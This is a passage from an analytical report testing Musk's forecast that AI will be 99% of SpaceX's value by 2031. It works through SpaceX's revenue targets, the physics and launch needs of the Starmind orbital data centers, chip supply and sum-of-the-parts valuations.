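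The $1 trillion revenue target cannot be checked contract by contract. After the August results, analysts expected SpaceX's 2026 revenue to be $45.9 billion, according to Patra and Kapadia. To reach $1 trillion four years later, SpaceX would have to more than double its revenue every year. In *Elon Musk delivers 'totally nuts' plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026), S&P Global analyst Melissa Otto called the target "ambitious" but possible if growth kept accelerating.

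In October Musk went further and predicted annualized revenue "somewhere between $500 billion and $1 trillion" by the end of 2027, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. 东方财富网 gives the lower figure as $100 billion, probably a mistranslation, since SpaceX expected to reach that a year earlier. Thirteen gigawatts at $30 to $50 a watt would bring in $390 billion to $650 billion, so the bottom of Musk's range follows from his other forecasts. Reaching the top would require 20 gigawatts at $50 a watt, and he had given 20 gigawatts only a small chance.

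The 2030 target depends on Starlink as well as AI. Musk said the split between businesses would be similar to the one SpaceX had projected before its share offering. He expected Starlink's revenue to grow tenfold even if the price of carrying data fell by 90%. Each new satellite is supposed to carry about ten times as much data, and SpaceX plans to launch about ten times as many satellites. Ten times the Connectivity segment's third-quarter revenue would be about $210 billion a year.

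AI would then have to supply most of the remaining $790 billion. That would take 16 to 26 gigawatts at Musk's prices, or about 40 gigawatts at the $20 a watt SpaceX earned in the third quarter. Musk expects to put much of the later capacity in orbit, where it wouldn't need a turbine permit or a grid connection.

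## Moving AI computing into orbit

Musk told staff that SpaceX would keep training AI models on the ground but would move inference, the work of answering users, onto its planned Starmind satellites. The company has had permission since November to launch up to a million of the satellites, and it expects to launch the first in 2027. The plan depends on Starship, which has reached orbit twice. If a Starship full of Starmind satellites took off every day for a year, SpaceX would add about 2.6 gigawatts of compute, much less than it hopes to add on the ground in 2027. Orbital computing is therefore unlikely to supply much of SpaceX's AI revenue before the 2030s.

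### How an orbital data center would work

The talk was the first time Musk had clearly divided the work between ground and orbit, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克内部放话：5年内AI将占SpaceX价值99%* (2026). The division makes technical sense because training depends on fast links between chips, which SpaceX has reportedly found hard to provide even between its data centers on the ground. A trained model can answer most requests on a single machine, so each satellite could work largely alone.

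The first satellite design is called AI1. SpaceX's product page, *Starmind*, lists a wingspan of 70 meters, a height of 20 meters and an average of 120 kilowatts for computing, with peaks of 150. On the August earnings call, Musk described the computer inside as essentially an optimized version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 AI chips. Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, its computing platform for the satellites, on 1 December (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

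AI1 would fly in a *sun-synchronous orbit*, which passes near the poles and turns slowly through the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. A satellite in this kind of orbit has sunlight almost all the time if it follows the line between day and night. Musk has said that solar panels are five times as effective in space as on the ground, and cheaper to make because they need less glass and no weather protection.

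Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Air or water carries that heat away on Earth, but a satellite in a vacuum can only radiate it. Pumps would therefore move the heat from the chips to large panels that give it off as infrared light. SpaceX says its satellites would need about a tenth as much extra power for cooling as data centers on the ground, which run chillers and fans.

Lasers would carry the answers to Starlink satellites, which would relay them to the ground. In June, Starlink could send about 800 terabits per second to its users, according to SpaceX. One gigawatt of Starmind would take about 8,300 satellites. If they shared a tenth of Starlink's capacity, each could send almost 10 gigabits per second, far more than 72 chips need for text, though video would use much more than text.

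SpaceX is building the Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, Texas, to produce the satellites. The company hopes to make and launch thousands of them "starting as soon as late 2027".

### A gigawatt in orbit

SpaceX's product page also lists AI1 at 70 kilowatts per ton. If that figure is based on the satellite's average power of 120 kilowatts, each satellite would weigh about 1.7 tons, and enough satellites for a megawatt of computing would weigh 14.3 tons. If it is based on peak power instead, each satellite would weigh 2.1 tons and the totals below would rise by a quarter.

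Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Assuming solar panels turn 25% of that into electricity, they produce 340 watts per square meter, so a megawatt requires about 2,900 square meters of panels. AI1 would need 350 square meters, or 440 at peak, which fits comfortably within its dimensions.

The power that a flat radiator gives off from both sides is

P = 2εσAT⁴

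where A is the panel's area, T its temperature above absolute zero, σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power) and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. At 60°C, or 333 kelvin, and with ε at 0.9, each square meter sheds about 1,250 watts. A megawatt then needs about 800 square meters. Cooler radiators would have to be much larger: at 20°C the area is about 1,330 square meters.

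According to The Space Review, the current Starship, version 3, can carry up to 100 tons to low Earth orbit. The last column of the table shows SpaceX's long-term goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing every year.

| | 1 megawatt | 1 gigawatt | 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 8 | 8,300 | 830,000 |
| Solar panels | 2,900 m² | 2.9 km² | 290 km² |
| Radiators | 800 m² | 0.8 km² | 80 km² |
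| Total mass | 14.3 tons | 14,300 tons | 1.43 million tons |
| Starship flights | 0.14 | 143 | 14,300 |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out power for pumps and lasers, the aging of the panels, and heat the radiators absorb from the Sun and Earth. They also assume that SpaceX can fit 58 satellites aboard each Starship, enough to reach its weight limit. Starship carried 26 satellites of another type on each of its two orbital flights. If it carried only 26 AI1 satellites per flight, launching a gigawatt would take about 320 flights.

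The satellite's low weight depends on radiators that nobody has yet used at this scale. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a feasibility study, says radiators from the International Space Station's era shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Shedding a megawatt would take 77 tons of them, five times the planned weight of the whole system. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the radiators' weight to between 2.8 and 5.9 tons. That would leave at least 8 tons per megawatt for the chips, solar panels and everything else, so SpaceX's target is tight but physically possible if the new radiators work.

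### From 2,500 tons a year to over a million

In the talk, Musk forecast a launch capacity close to what the satellites would need. At 70 kilowatts per ton, launching a million tons a year would put 70 gigawatts of computing into orbit annually, and ten million tons, his longer-term figure, would put up 700 gigawatts.

SpaceX would have to launch 400 times the 2,500 tons a year that Musk gave for its Falcon rockets. His figure was a little high, since SpaceX delivered 1,041 tons in 78 launches in the first half of 2026, a pace of about 2,100 tons a year.

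At 100 tons a flight, launching a million tons a year would take 10,000 flights, more than one an hour. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reported that Musk used the same number in an interview on 5 February. He thought 20 to 30 Starships could make that many flights, so each would have to fly about once a day. In 2025 SpaceX set its record with 165 orbital launches.

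In that interview, Musk also predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within 30 to 36 months, or by some time between August 2028 and February 2029. Within five years, he said, SpaceX would launch and operate "every year more AI in space than the cumulative total on earth." The headline of Ma's article reduces this to the weaker claim that orbit will have more AI capacity than Earth, which would come true within a year at the pace Musk described.

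SpaceX would need about 1,430 full Starships in a single year to put as much AI computing in orbit as the 10 gigawatts it plans to have on Earth in 2031. Matching all the AI computing on Earth would take several times as many, because other companies have data centers too. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), a briefing for the satellite industry, counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared so far, across three sites. If all of them carried only AI satellites, SpaceX could add about one gigawatt a year.

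SpaceX can apply for more launches, and it told investors in August that it was preparing for thousands a year from Texas and Florida. But hourly flights would need far more fuel, pads, inspections and clear airspace than any launch site has ever had. Musk's million tons a year looks out of reach by 2031, so his February forecast does too.

### Starship's first flights to orbit

Starship made progress in the second half of 2026 but remained far from hourly flights. On 24 July it released Starlink's new V3 satellites on a test that stopped short of orbit, so the satellites burned up. Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit, according to *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026). One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early, as did one of the six on the upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship. Flight controllers debated whether to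 continue, then went ahead and released 26 working V3 satellites. They shortened the planned ten-hour flight to just over three hours.

That was arguably the first Starship flight to help earn revenue. SpaceX will use the satellites to serve Starlink subscribers, though no outside customer paid for the flight. A SpaceX commentator said the satellites added as much internet capacity as 20 launches of the company's smaller Falcon 9 rocket.

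Flight 15 took off on 13 November and put another 26 satellites into orbit. After more than 22 hours, the ship flew back to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it. This was the first time a tower had caught a returning ship, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, which has most of the rocket's engines, but diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico, where it was lost. Xinhua reported a splashdown, while EconoTimes reported in the headline of *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) that the booster exploded first.

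Catching the ship matters a great deal for Starmind, because SpaceX cannot make launches cheap if it has to build a new upper stage each time. The company still has to show that it can catch both the booster and the ship on one flight and relaunch them soon afterwards. Canales counted only two Starship missions to orbit by 1 December, so the ship from Flight 15 had not flown to orbit again.

In late September, Musk wrote that hourly flights were two to three years away. The last two flights were 46 days apart, about 1,100 times the interval he predicted.

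### Whether orbit could beat the ground on cost

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, which limits how much free sunlight in orbit can save. At an assumed price of four cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of computing running for five years uses about $1.8 billion of electricity. According to Canales's publication, the chief executive of the orbital computing startup Starcloud cited a launch price of $500 per kilogram in March. At that price, launching the satellites for a gigawatt would cost $7.1 billion. The launch price would have to fall to about $120 per kilogram for electricity savings alone to cover it. At $30 per kilogram, a figure Starcloud has also used, launch would cost $0.4 billion.

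SpaceX hasn't settled on one forecast for how cheap launch will become. Johnsen, the finance chief, told analysts that Starship aimed to cut launch costs to a tenth of Falcon 9's. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported a projected 99% fall in the cost of reaching orbit, to a hundredth. Johnsen also expected Starship to carry four times as much as Falcon 9. If his tenfold cut was per flight, the cost per ton would fall to a fortieth, a smaller cut than Axios reported.

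In orbit, SpaceX would avoid the cost of buildings, turbines and cooling plants, but it would have to pay for satellites and would still need the same expensive chips. Canales reviewed four independent cost models. Their estimates for computing in orbit ranged from about 50% more expensive than equivalent capacity on Earth to more than three times as expensive.

The better argument for orbit is speed. In February, Musk said utilities could not build power stations fast enough for AI and manufacturers could not make enough gas turbines. Land and permits are also obstacles on Earth, and none of these limits applies in space. SpaceX earned about $28 to $34 a year for each watt it rented out in the third quarter, so waiting for electricity is very expensive.

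If orbital data centers cost 50% more than SpaceX's ground data centers, the extra $11 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt equals roughly four to seven months of rent, before running costs. A company waiting longer than that for a grid connection might do better in space. If they cost three times as much, the extra spending equals roughly 16 months to two and a half years of rent, and very few ground projects would be slow enough to make orbit the better choice.

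Moving AI computing into orbit only makes sense if electricity is scarcer than chips. When chips are the limit, each chip SpaceX puts in orbit is one it cannot install in Memphis, where it could start earning revenue sooner. Forethought estimated that Starship launches could become cheap and frequent enough for meaningful orbital computing in three to five years if development stays roughly on track, but warned that chip production might be the bottleneck by then.

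SpaceX's plans suggest that power on Earth will not run out soon. Musk expects the company to have about 15 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2027. On the August earnings call, he concentrated on ground data centers (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*).

Others are taking the idea seriously too. Deutsche Bank wrote in January that the challenges of orbital data centers were more about engineering than physics, according to Ma. Google's Project Suncatcher could launch a prototype in 2027. By the end of July, the Chinese company ADASPACE had launched 12 satellites for its planned computing network and Starcloud had launched one, according to newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026). SpaceX had launched no computing satellites of its own, though in November 2025 it carried Starcloud's test satellite into orbit with an AI server on board.

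SpaceX was more careful in its share offering documents than Musk was in his interview. It wrote that its goal of 100 gigawatts a year "will require thousands of launches per year", as quoted by Canales. At 100 tons a flight, the goal would take more than 14,000 launches a year, so SpaceX may be counting on a larger Starship or lighter satellites. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) not to place "undue reliance" on its statements about future markets. It listed among the sources for its market data an article on orbital data centers by Philip Johnston, who is not a neutral expert because he is Starcloud's chief executive.

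### Radiation, repairs and aging chips

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space can flip a bit in a chip's memory or slowly damage the chip. SpaceX can add shielding, which makes the satellite heavier, or check the results and repeat any calculation that fails. Errors do less harm in inference than in training, because they usually spoil one answer rather than weeks of work.

Broken parts are a bigger problem. A technician can replace a failed chip in a ground data center the same day, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken. At an assumed failure rate of 5% of chips per year, a satellite would lose almost a quarter of its computing power in five years.

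Chips also go out of date quickly. On the ground, SpaceX can put new ones into the same building and keep using the turbines, cables and cooling. A satellite operator has to launch a whole new satellite, with new solar panels and radiators as well as new chips. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining a fleet of a million would require 200,000 replacements a year, or about 3,400 Starship flights.

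### The license for a million satellites

On 30 January, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites. Its application called the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026). The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the energy they use, and a level-two civilization uses all the power of a star. In the August talk, Musk took the idea further and called a "sentient sun" one of humanity's ultimate aims.

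The FCC approved the application on 25 November, allowing SpaceX to place up to a million satellites between 500 and 1,002 kilometers above Earth. SpaceX has to launch one by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). It could meet the first deadline without launching any of them before August 2031, when Musk's 99% forecast comes due.

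The FCC said the commercial viability of orbital data centers was not its concern, and it required no bond, a deposit that a company forfeits if it fails to launch. It also rejected objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, and declined to review the plan's environmental effects. Canales, who discloses having worked at Viasat, concluded that the evidence supports a pilot fleet at most.

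Debris could still limit how many satellites SpaceX can launch. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers, but the company's layout puts nearly all of them higher. The thin upper atmosphere drags a dead satellite down within years at lower altitudes, but one much higher up can stay in orbit for decades or centuries, crossing the paths of others. The FCC postponed its decision on SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in very high orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

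Existing constellations have about 15,000 satellites in total, according to Techstrong IT's *SpaceX and NVIDIA Team Up for Starmind Orbital AI*, so the full fleet would have nearly 70 times as many. Each satellite would be 70 meters wide, which would make it a larger target for debris and potentially a bright object in astronomers' images.

The first satellites should avoid the worst of these problems. Notebookcheck reports that AI1 will operate at about 600 kilometers and that SpaceX plans to launch the first prototypes in early 2027. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* says the first Starmind satellite with Nvidia's new chips is due in late 2027, so the earliest prototypes may carry different chips.

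### Chips from the Terafab

SpaceX wants to make the satellites' chips itself at the Terafab, a plant it is planning with Tesla, Musk's electric car company. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," Musk said in March, quoted in SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*.

With 72 chips in each satellite, SpaceX would need about 60 million chips a year to launch 100 gigawatts. That is 25 times the number it plans to install on the ground in 2027, which is already a large order for Nvidia. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) estimated that the whole million-satellite fleet would need tens of millions of chips, perhaps as many as 100 million.

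Since March, Musk has committed SpaceX to Nvidia's chips, and the first Starmind satellites will use them too. According to the product page, the satellites can still use chips from any supplier, so SpaceX could switch to chips from the Terafab later. Plants for advanced chips usually take several years to build and even longer to run well, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run one. For at least the first few years, SpaceX will probably have to divide its Nvidia chips between Starmind and its ground data centers.

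### Factories and a catapult on the Moon

Musk's most distant plan would get around the limits on launching from Earth. On the August earnings call, he described factories on the Moon staffed by robots, an idea he admitted "sounds totally nuts", according to The Next Web. He also described what CNET's *SpaceX’s Future Plans Hinge Heavily on Starlink and Grok* called a "moon catapult", a long electric rail along the lunar surface that would launch satellites or their parts into space.

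Payloads are easier to launch from the Moon than from Earth. The Moon has no air to slow them down, and they need about 2.4 kilometers per second to escape its gravity, compared with 11.2 for Earth's. A solar-powered rail could accelerate them to that speed without burning any fuel. But the factories would have to make solar panels, radiators and structures from lunar rock, and no one has yet made anything there on an industrial scale. Chips would probably still come from Earth, since they are light and extremely hard to make.

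SpaceX first has to land people on the Moon, which its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in August it expected to do by 2028. NASA plans to test the lunar version of Starship in Earth orbit in 2027, alongside a lander from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin. A crewed landing could follow in early 2028. Even if both dates hold, SpaceX would have little more than three years to build lunar factories before August 2031.

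## What it would take for AI to be 99% of SpaceX's value

To be 99% of SpaceX's value, AI would have to be worth 99 times as much as Starlink, the rockets and everything else the company owns combined. If those businesses are worth $500 billion, near the bottom of the published estimates, AI would need to be worth $49.5 trillion. That is about 26 times the value of the whole company in early December 2026. SpaceX is very unlikely to get there by August 2031, and it would be even harder if Starlink grows as Musk forecasts.

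### What "value" means here

Musk presumably used "value" to mean the price investors would put on the company. Investors buy shares in SpaceX as a whole, so the AI segment has no share price of its own, and its part of the total can only be estimated.

Analysts make that estimate with a *sum-of-the-parts valuation*. They value each business separately, add up the results and the company's cash, then subtract its debt. DeChesare, who writes about investment banking, considers this the best method for SpaceX because its three divisions differ so much in growth, profit margins and maturity.

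One way to value each part is to find similar companies on the stock market and apply their ratio of price to revenue or profit. This works badly for SpaceX, which has no close equivalent in any of its businesses, as the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, pointed out before the share offering. He used a *discounted cash flow* model instead, which adds up the cash a business should produce in each future year:

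V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

V is the value today, C₁ is the cash left after costs and investments in the first year, and r is the yearly return investors require. At a rate of 9.3%, a dollar received in ten years is worth 41 cents today. Most of a young business's value comes from distant years, so careful analysts can reach very different valuations.

SpaceX's businesses also overlap. Starlink depends on cheap launches, and the Starmind computing satellites would depend on both Starship and Starlink. An analyst can reasonably credit the savings from cheap launches either to the rockets or to the businesses that use them, and the choice changes AI's share of SpaceX's value.

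### What analysts think the parts are worth

The investment research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $63 a share just before the company sold stock at $135. Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, attributed about $40 of that to launch and Starlink together and $16.50 to AI. The remainder was mostly cash from the offering. Their AI figure is an average of three scenarios:

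| Scenario | Probability | Value of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital data centers fail | 43% | −$82 billion |
| They work on a modest scale | 50% | $284 billion |
| They supply a fifth of AI computing by 2040 | 7% | $1,370 billion |
| Weighted average | | $203 billion |

In the best scenario, AI makes up 70% of a company worth $1.97 trillion. Owens and colleagues calculated that an investor would have to give that scenario a 77% chance to justify the $135 offer price. At that probability, AI would be about two thirds of SpaceX's value.

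Morningstar's revenue forecasts for AI already look too low. Even in its best scenario, it expected $26.4 billion in 2029 and $32.1 billion in 2030, while SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already $30.2 billion annualized. In August, Morningstar's *SpaceX Earnings* left the forecast unchanged after the second-quarter results. Caution was reasonable, since Anthropic may leave and the chips are expensive, but an update would probably give AI a larger share of SpaceX's value.

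Morgan Stanley is much more optimistic. Its analyst Adam Jonas set a target of $300 a share. El-Balad's *Adam Jonas Puts Why SpaceX Launches At $8 Per Share* (2026) breaks this down into $8 for launches sold to outside customers, $118 for connectivity and $165 for "enterprise AI". Pixel Envy's *Morgan Stanley Says the ‘Space’ in SpaceX Is Worth About $8* cites the Financial Times for the launch figure. These add up to $291, of which AI is 57%. Morgan Stanley helped sell SpaceX's shares in June, so it has a conflict of interest.

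Jonas also described a bull case of $600 a share, or roughly $8 trillion for the company, according to Basenor's *Morgan Stanley Initiates SpaceX Coverage*. Even if all of the extra $300 came from AI, AI's share would be just under 80%.

Damodaran's forecasts for 2036 imply a lower share. In a later set of slides, *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!*, he doubled his forecast of SpaceX's AI revenue to $160 billion but cut the operating margin to 25%, for an operating profit of $40 billion. His figures imply profits of about $72 billion from Starlink, $32 billion from launches and $15 billion from possible new businesses. AI would earn a quarter of the total profit, but probably account for less than a quarter of SpaceX's value because it needs the most investment.

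When SpaceX bought xAI in February, the deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion, according to *SpaceX Initiation Report* (Granda, 2026). That made AI 20% of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies, so the deal is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

Subtracting the value of SpaceX's other businesses from its market value does not give a clearer answer, because estimates of those businesses differ widely. El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026) put the market value at $1.9 trillion in early December. By Morningstar's figures, launch and Starlink are worth about $0.5 trillion, which leaves $1.4 trillion for AI, or 74%. Granda valued SpaceX without xAI at $1.4 trillion, which leaves $0.5 trillion for AI, or 26%.

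### The arithmetic of 99%

If AI's share of the total is s and everything else is worth N, AI is worth N × s/(1 − s). The last few percentage points are by far the hardest:

| AI's share | AI's value relative to the rest | AI's value if the rest is worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 times | $0.5 trillion |
| 80% | 4 times | $2 trillion |
| 90% | 9 times | $4.5 trillion |
| 95% | 19 times | $9.5 trillion |
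| 99% | 99 times | $49.5 trillion |

Musk may have used 99% loosely to mean "nearly all". But if the rest of SpaceX is worth the same in both cases, a 99% share requires an AI business worth 11 times as much as a 90% share does.

A higher estimate for Starlink raises the requirement further. The next table starts from three of the valuations above, excluding cash and debt, and from an even split. The last column shows how fast AI's value would have to grow each year for five years, relative to the rest of the company.

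| Starting point | Everything else | AI's share now | AI's value at 99% | Yearly growth relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI purchase | $1.0 trillion | 20% | $99 trillion | 3.3 times |
| Morningstar | $0.5 trillion | 29% | $50 trillion | 3.0 times |
| Even split | $0.5 trillion | 50% | $50 trillion | 2.5 times |
| Morgan Stanley | $1.7 trillion | 57% | $166 trillion | 2.4 times |

The dollar figures assume that the other businesses do not gain value. If they grew by 20% a year and AI started at half of SpaceX's value, AI would have to triple in value every year. If AI started at 90%, its value relative to the other businesses would still have to multiply by 1.6 each year.

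SpaceX's valuation rose 24-fold in just over five years, from $74 billion in April 2021 to $1.75 trillion at the share offering, according to Owens and colleagues, though part of the rise came from buying xAI. SpaceX would have to grow slightly faster than that to go from $1.9 trillion to $50 trillion by August 2031. It would also have to add $48 trillion in value, compared with less than $2 trillion in the earlier rise.

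To be worth $49.5 trillion at 25 times yearly operating profit, the AI business would also have to earn about $2 trillion a year. At Damodaran's 25% margin, that would require $7.9 trillion of revenue, about eight times what Musk expects for the entire company in 2030. Investors might accept a higher multiple if they expected rapid growth to continue, but even at 50 times profit, AI would need about $4 trillion of revenue.

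Reaching 99% of revenue would be easier, though still very hard. SpaceX's other businesses brought in revenue at an annual rate of $28 billion in the third quarter. If those businesses stopped growing, AI would need to bring in about $2.8 trillion a year. At Musk's price of $30 to $50 a watt, that would take between 56 and 93 gigawatts of computing.

But Musk expects Starlink's revenue to grow tenfold, to about $210 billion a year. If that happens by 2030 and SpaceX reaches his target of $1 trillion in annual revenue, AI can bring in at most 79% of it. For AI to be 99% of the company's value, investors would have to pay about 26 times as much for a dollar of AI revenue as for a dollar of Starlink revenue.

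Investors would need an extraordinary reason to value AI at 99% of SpaceX. Under Musk's revenue forecasts, which are already very ambitious, AI would be about two thirds of the value if Starlink keeps its current 45% operating margin, AI reaches 25%, and investors pay the same multiple of profit for both. If AI matched Starlink's margin, its share would be 79%.

### Why current profit points the other way

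In the third quarter, AI earned 15% of SpaceX's operating income. For AI to be 99% of the company's value on those results, investors would have to pay more than 500 times as much for a dollar of AI profit as for a dollar of profit from its other businesses.

One quarter's profit is a poor guide to the value of a business growing this fast, and a ratio based on AI's first small profit will look extreme. Shareholders can reasonably value AI more highly than its current earnings alone would justify if they expect those earnings to multiply.

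SpaceX's need for cash is a more lasting problem. Despite its high price target, Morgan Stanley expects the company's capital expenditure to reach $300 billion a year by 2031, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). Before 2035, the bank does not expect SpaceX to have any cash left over after investment. The company would need about $670 billion of outside money from 2027 to 2034, an average of about $84 billion a year.

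In a discounted cash flow model, those years of spending count against AI's value. An analyst valuing SpaceX in August 2031 would therefore have to base almost all of that value on profits from the middle of the 2030s onward. Starlink would by then have a long record of earnings. AI could still be worth much more than Starlink, but only if investors were very confident in those future profits.

### Other ways to reach 99%

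AI's share would also rise if the rest of SpaceX lost value. At the company's current value of $1.9 trillion, everything outside AI would have to be worth only $19 billion for AI to reach 99%. Starlink's segment earns that much operating income in about two years, and its revenue is growing quickly. Only a disaster, such as a collision that made Starlink's orbits unusable, would plausibly reduce the segment's value to $19 billion.

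SpaceX could instead sell Starlink or spin it off, which would sharply raise AI's share without making AI more valuable. But Musk is counting on Starlink to help pay for the data centers and carry Starmind's traffic, so he has good reason to keep it.

AI's share could also rise if SpaceX counted more of its business as AI. SpaceX flew 28 of its 38 second-quarter launches for itself, by El-Balad's count, and the benefit shows up mainly in Starlink's results. If Starship later launches mostly computing satellites, the same approach would credit most of Starship's value to AI.

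That would be a fair way to count, but it would leave AI far below 99%. In Morgan Stanley's valuation, moving the entire launch business into AI raises AI's share from 57% to 59%, because nearly all the rest is Starlink. To reach 99%, SpaceX would have to count Starlink as AI too, perhaps on the grounds that its satellites would relay Starmind's answers. SpaceX could then meet Musk's forecast just by reorganizing its accounts, so a fair test would keep the segments as they were when he spoke.

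### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX's prospectus offers some support for the idea that AI will dwarf everything else. It includes an estimate of the company's *total addressable market*, which Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) explains as the most revenue SpaceX could make if it won every possible customer. SpaceX put this at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia:

| Market | Estimated size |
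|---|---|
| Space | $0.37 trillion |
| Starlink broadband | $0.87 trillion |
| Starlink mobile | $0.74 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI consumer subscriptions | $0.76 trillion |
| Digital advertising | $0.6 trillion |
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |

The last four rows cover the AI market and total $26.5 trillion. Smaller published figures for that market, such as the "nearly $23 trillion" in *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*, seem to include only applications for businesses.

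Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) calculated that AI is 93% of the market SpaceX described. Even by SpaceX's own estimate, then, AI's market is only 13 times the size of the others combined, well below the 99 times that a 99% share would require.

The applications estimate is also hard to believe as a market for software. It equals about three quarters of annual US GDP, so it makes sense only if AI takes over much of the work companies now pay people to do. Damodaran called SpaceX's estimates for launch and connectivity "overreaches" and put the market for AI products and services at $3 trillion to $4 trillion.

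To value a company from the size of its market, an analyst also has to estimate how much of the market the company will win, how much of its revenue it will keep as profit and how much it will have to invest. SpaceX's three businesses have very different prospects on each of these.

Damodaran expects a $100 billion launch market and a $160 billion satellite internet market by 2036, so AI makes up between 92% and 94% of the markets he considers, almost exactly the share in the prospectus. But he expects SpaceX to win 70% of the launch market and 75% of satellite internet, where it has few serious rivals. The $160 billion of AI revenue he forecasts would be only 4% to 5% of the AI market and would earn a much lower margin, so AI would contribute a quarter of SpaceX's profit.

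### Musk's record with forecasts like this

In September 2025 Musk wrote on X that about 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus, its humanoid robot. Like the SpaceX forecast, this predicted that a new product would be worth far more than the company's established business. He gave no deadline, and Tesla was not yet selling the robots. The SpaceX forecast has a much stronger starting point, because AI already supplies half the company's revenue. But it also sets a date and requires AI to be worth 99 times the rest of the company, compared with four times for Optimus.

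His dated forecasts have a mixed record:

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships to Mars in 2022 | 2017 | Starship first reached orbit in September 2026 |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Tesla began a small robotaxi service in 2025 |
| Grok 4.6 in about a week | August 2026 | Released eight days later |
| Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks | August 2026 | Released after almost six weeks |
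| Two gigawatts of computing by the end of 2026 | August 2026 | Probably passed by early December |
| AI revenue above all other revenue in about September | August 2026 | Very probably true |

The Motley Fool reported the two-gigawatt forecast from the August earnings call. Musk's forecasts here are well-known or recent examples rather than a random sample, so they cannot give a reliable success rate. But his older Mars and robotaxi forecasts depended on technology that nobody had finished, and he missed them by years, while in August 2026 he was mostly predicting the next few weeks or months of work that his staff had already started.

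His forecast for 2031 is more like his robotaxi forecast, because SpaceX would need far more computing power, many more customers and probably a version of Grok that businesses prefer to Claude.

Granda expected investors to stretch Musk's timelines by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 while still believing in the direction. That would extend the 99% forecast from five years to between 7.5 and 12.5, or from early 2034 to early 2039. Even with the extra time, AI could keep growing and still not become worth 99 times as much as Starlink, especially if Starlink grows too.

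Musk's track record is still a good reason to think AI could become most of SpaceX's value, though it offers little support for a number as extreme as 99%. Damodaran credits him with telling stories about business that sound outlandish at first and later become conventional wisdom, and few people in 2002 expected SpaceX to dominate the launch industry.

### What could settle the question by August 2031

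The forecast is easiest to rule out using SpaceX's total market value. Starlink's segment earned operating income at an annual rate of about $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it still earns at least that much in 2031 and is worth a modest ten times its earnings, it will be worth at least $95 billion. For AI to be 99% of the total, SpaceX would then have to be worth at least $9.5 trillion, five times its value in early December 2026. If SpaceX is worth less than that in 2031, the forecast will be false by almost any reasonable estimate.

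A value above $9.5 trillion would not prove Musk right, because Starlink would probably be worth far more than $95 billion. The best evidence would be a separate market price for Starlink, which SpaceX could provide by listing some Starlink shares. Without one, the fairest test would be several independent sum-of-the-parts valuations that use SpaceX's August 2026 segments. Musk would be right if most of them put AI at 98.5% or more of SpaceX's value. If they put it around 95%, he would be wrong about the number but right that almost everything else had become minor.

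Investors can get useful evidence before 2031. If AI started at half of SpaceX's value in August 2026 and reached 99% five years later, growing at a constant rate relative to the rest of the company, its share would be about 71% in August 2027, 86% a year later and 94% in 2029. If Starlink still made up a third of the company's estimated value in 2028, AI would be far behind that pace. AI's share of operating income should rise too, though perhaps more slowly. If Starlink still earned a large part of SpaceX's profit in 2031, AI could be 99% of the value only if investors expected its profits to grow enormously after that.

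## How investors, analysts and the press received the remarks

Musk's talk had little visible effect on SpaceX's share price, and almost no financial analysts seem to have addressed the 99% figure. The shares jumped 23% over 6 and 7 August, before SpaceX posted the video. They rose more than 9% the day after the third-quarter results in October, when investors had also just learned that SpaceX might merge with Tesla.

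### A fall and a recovery before the talk

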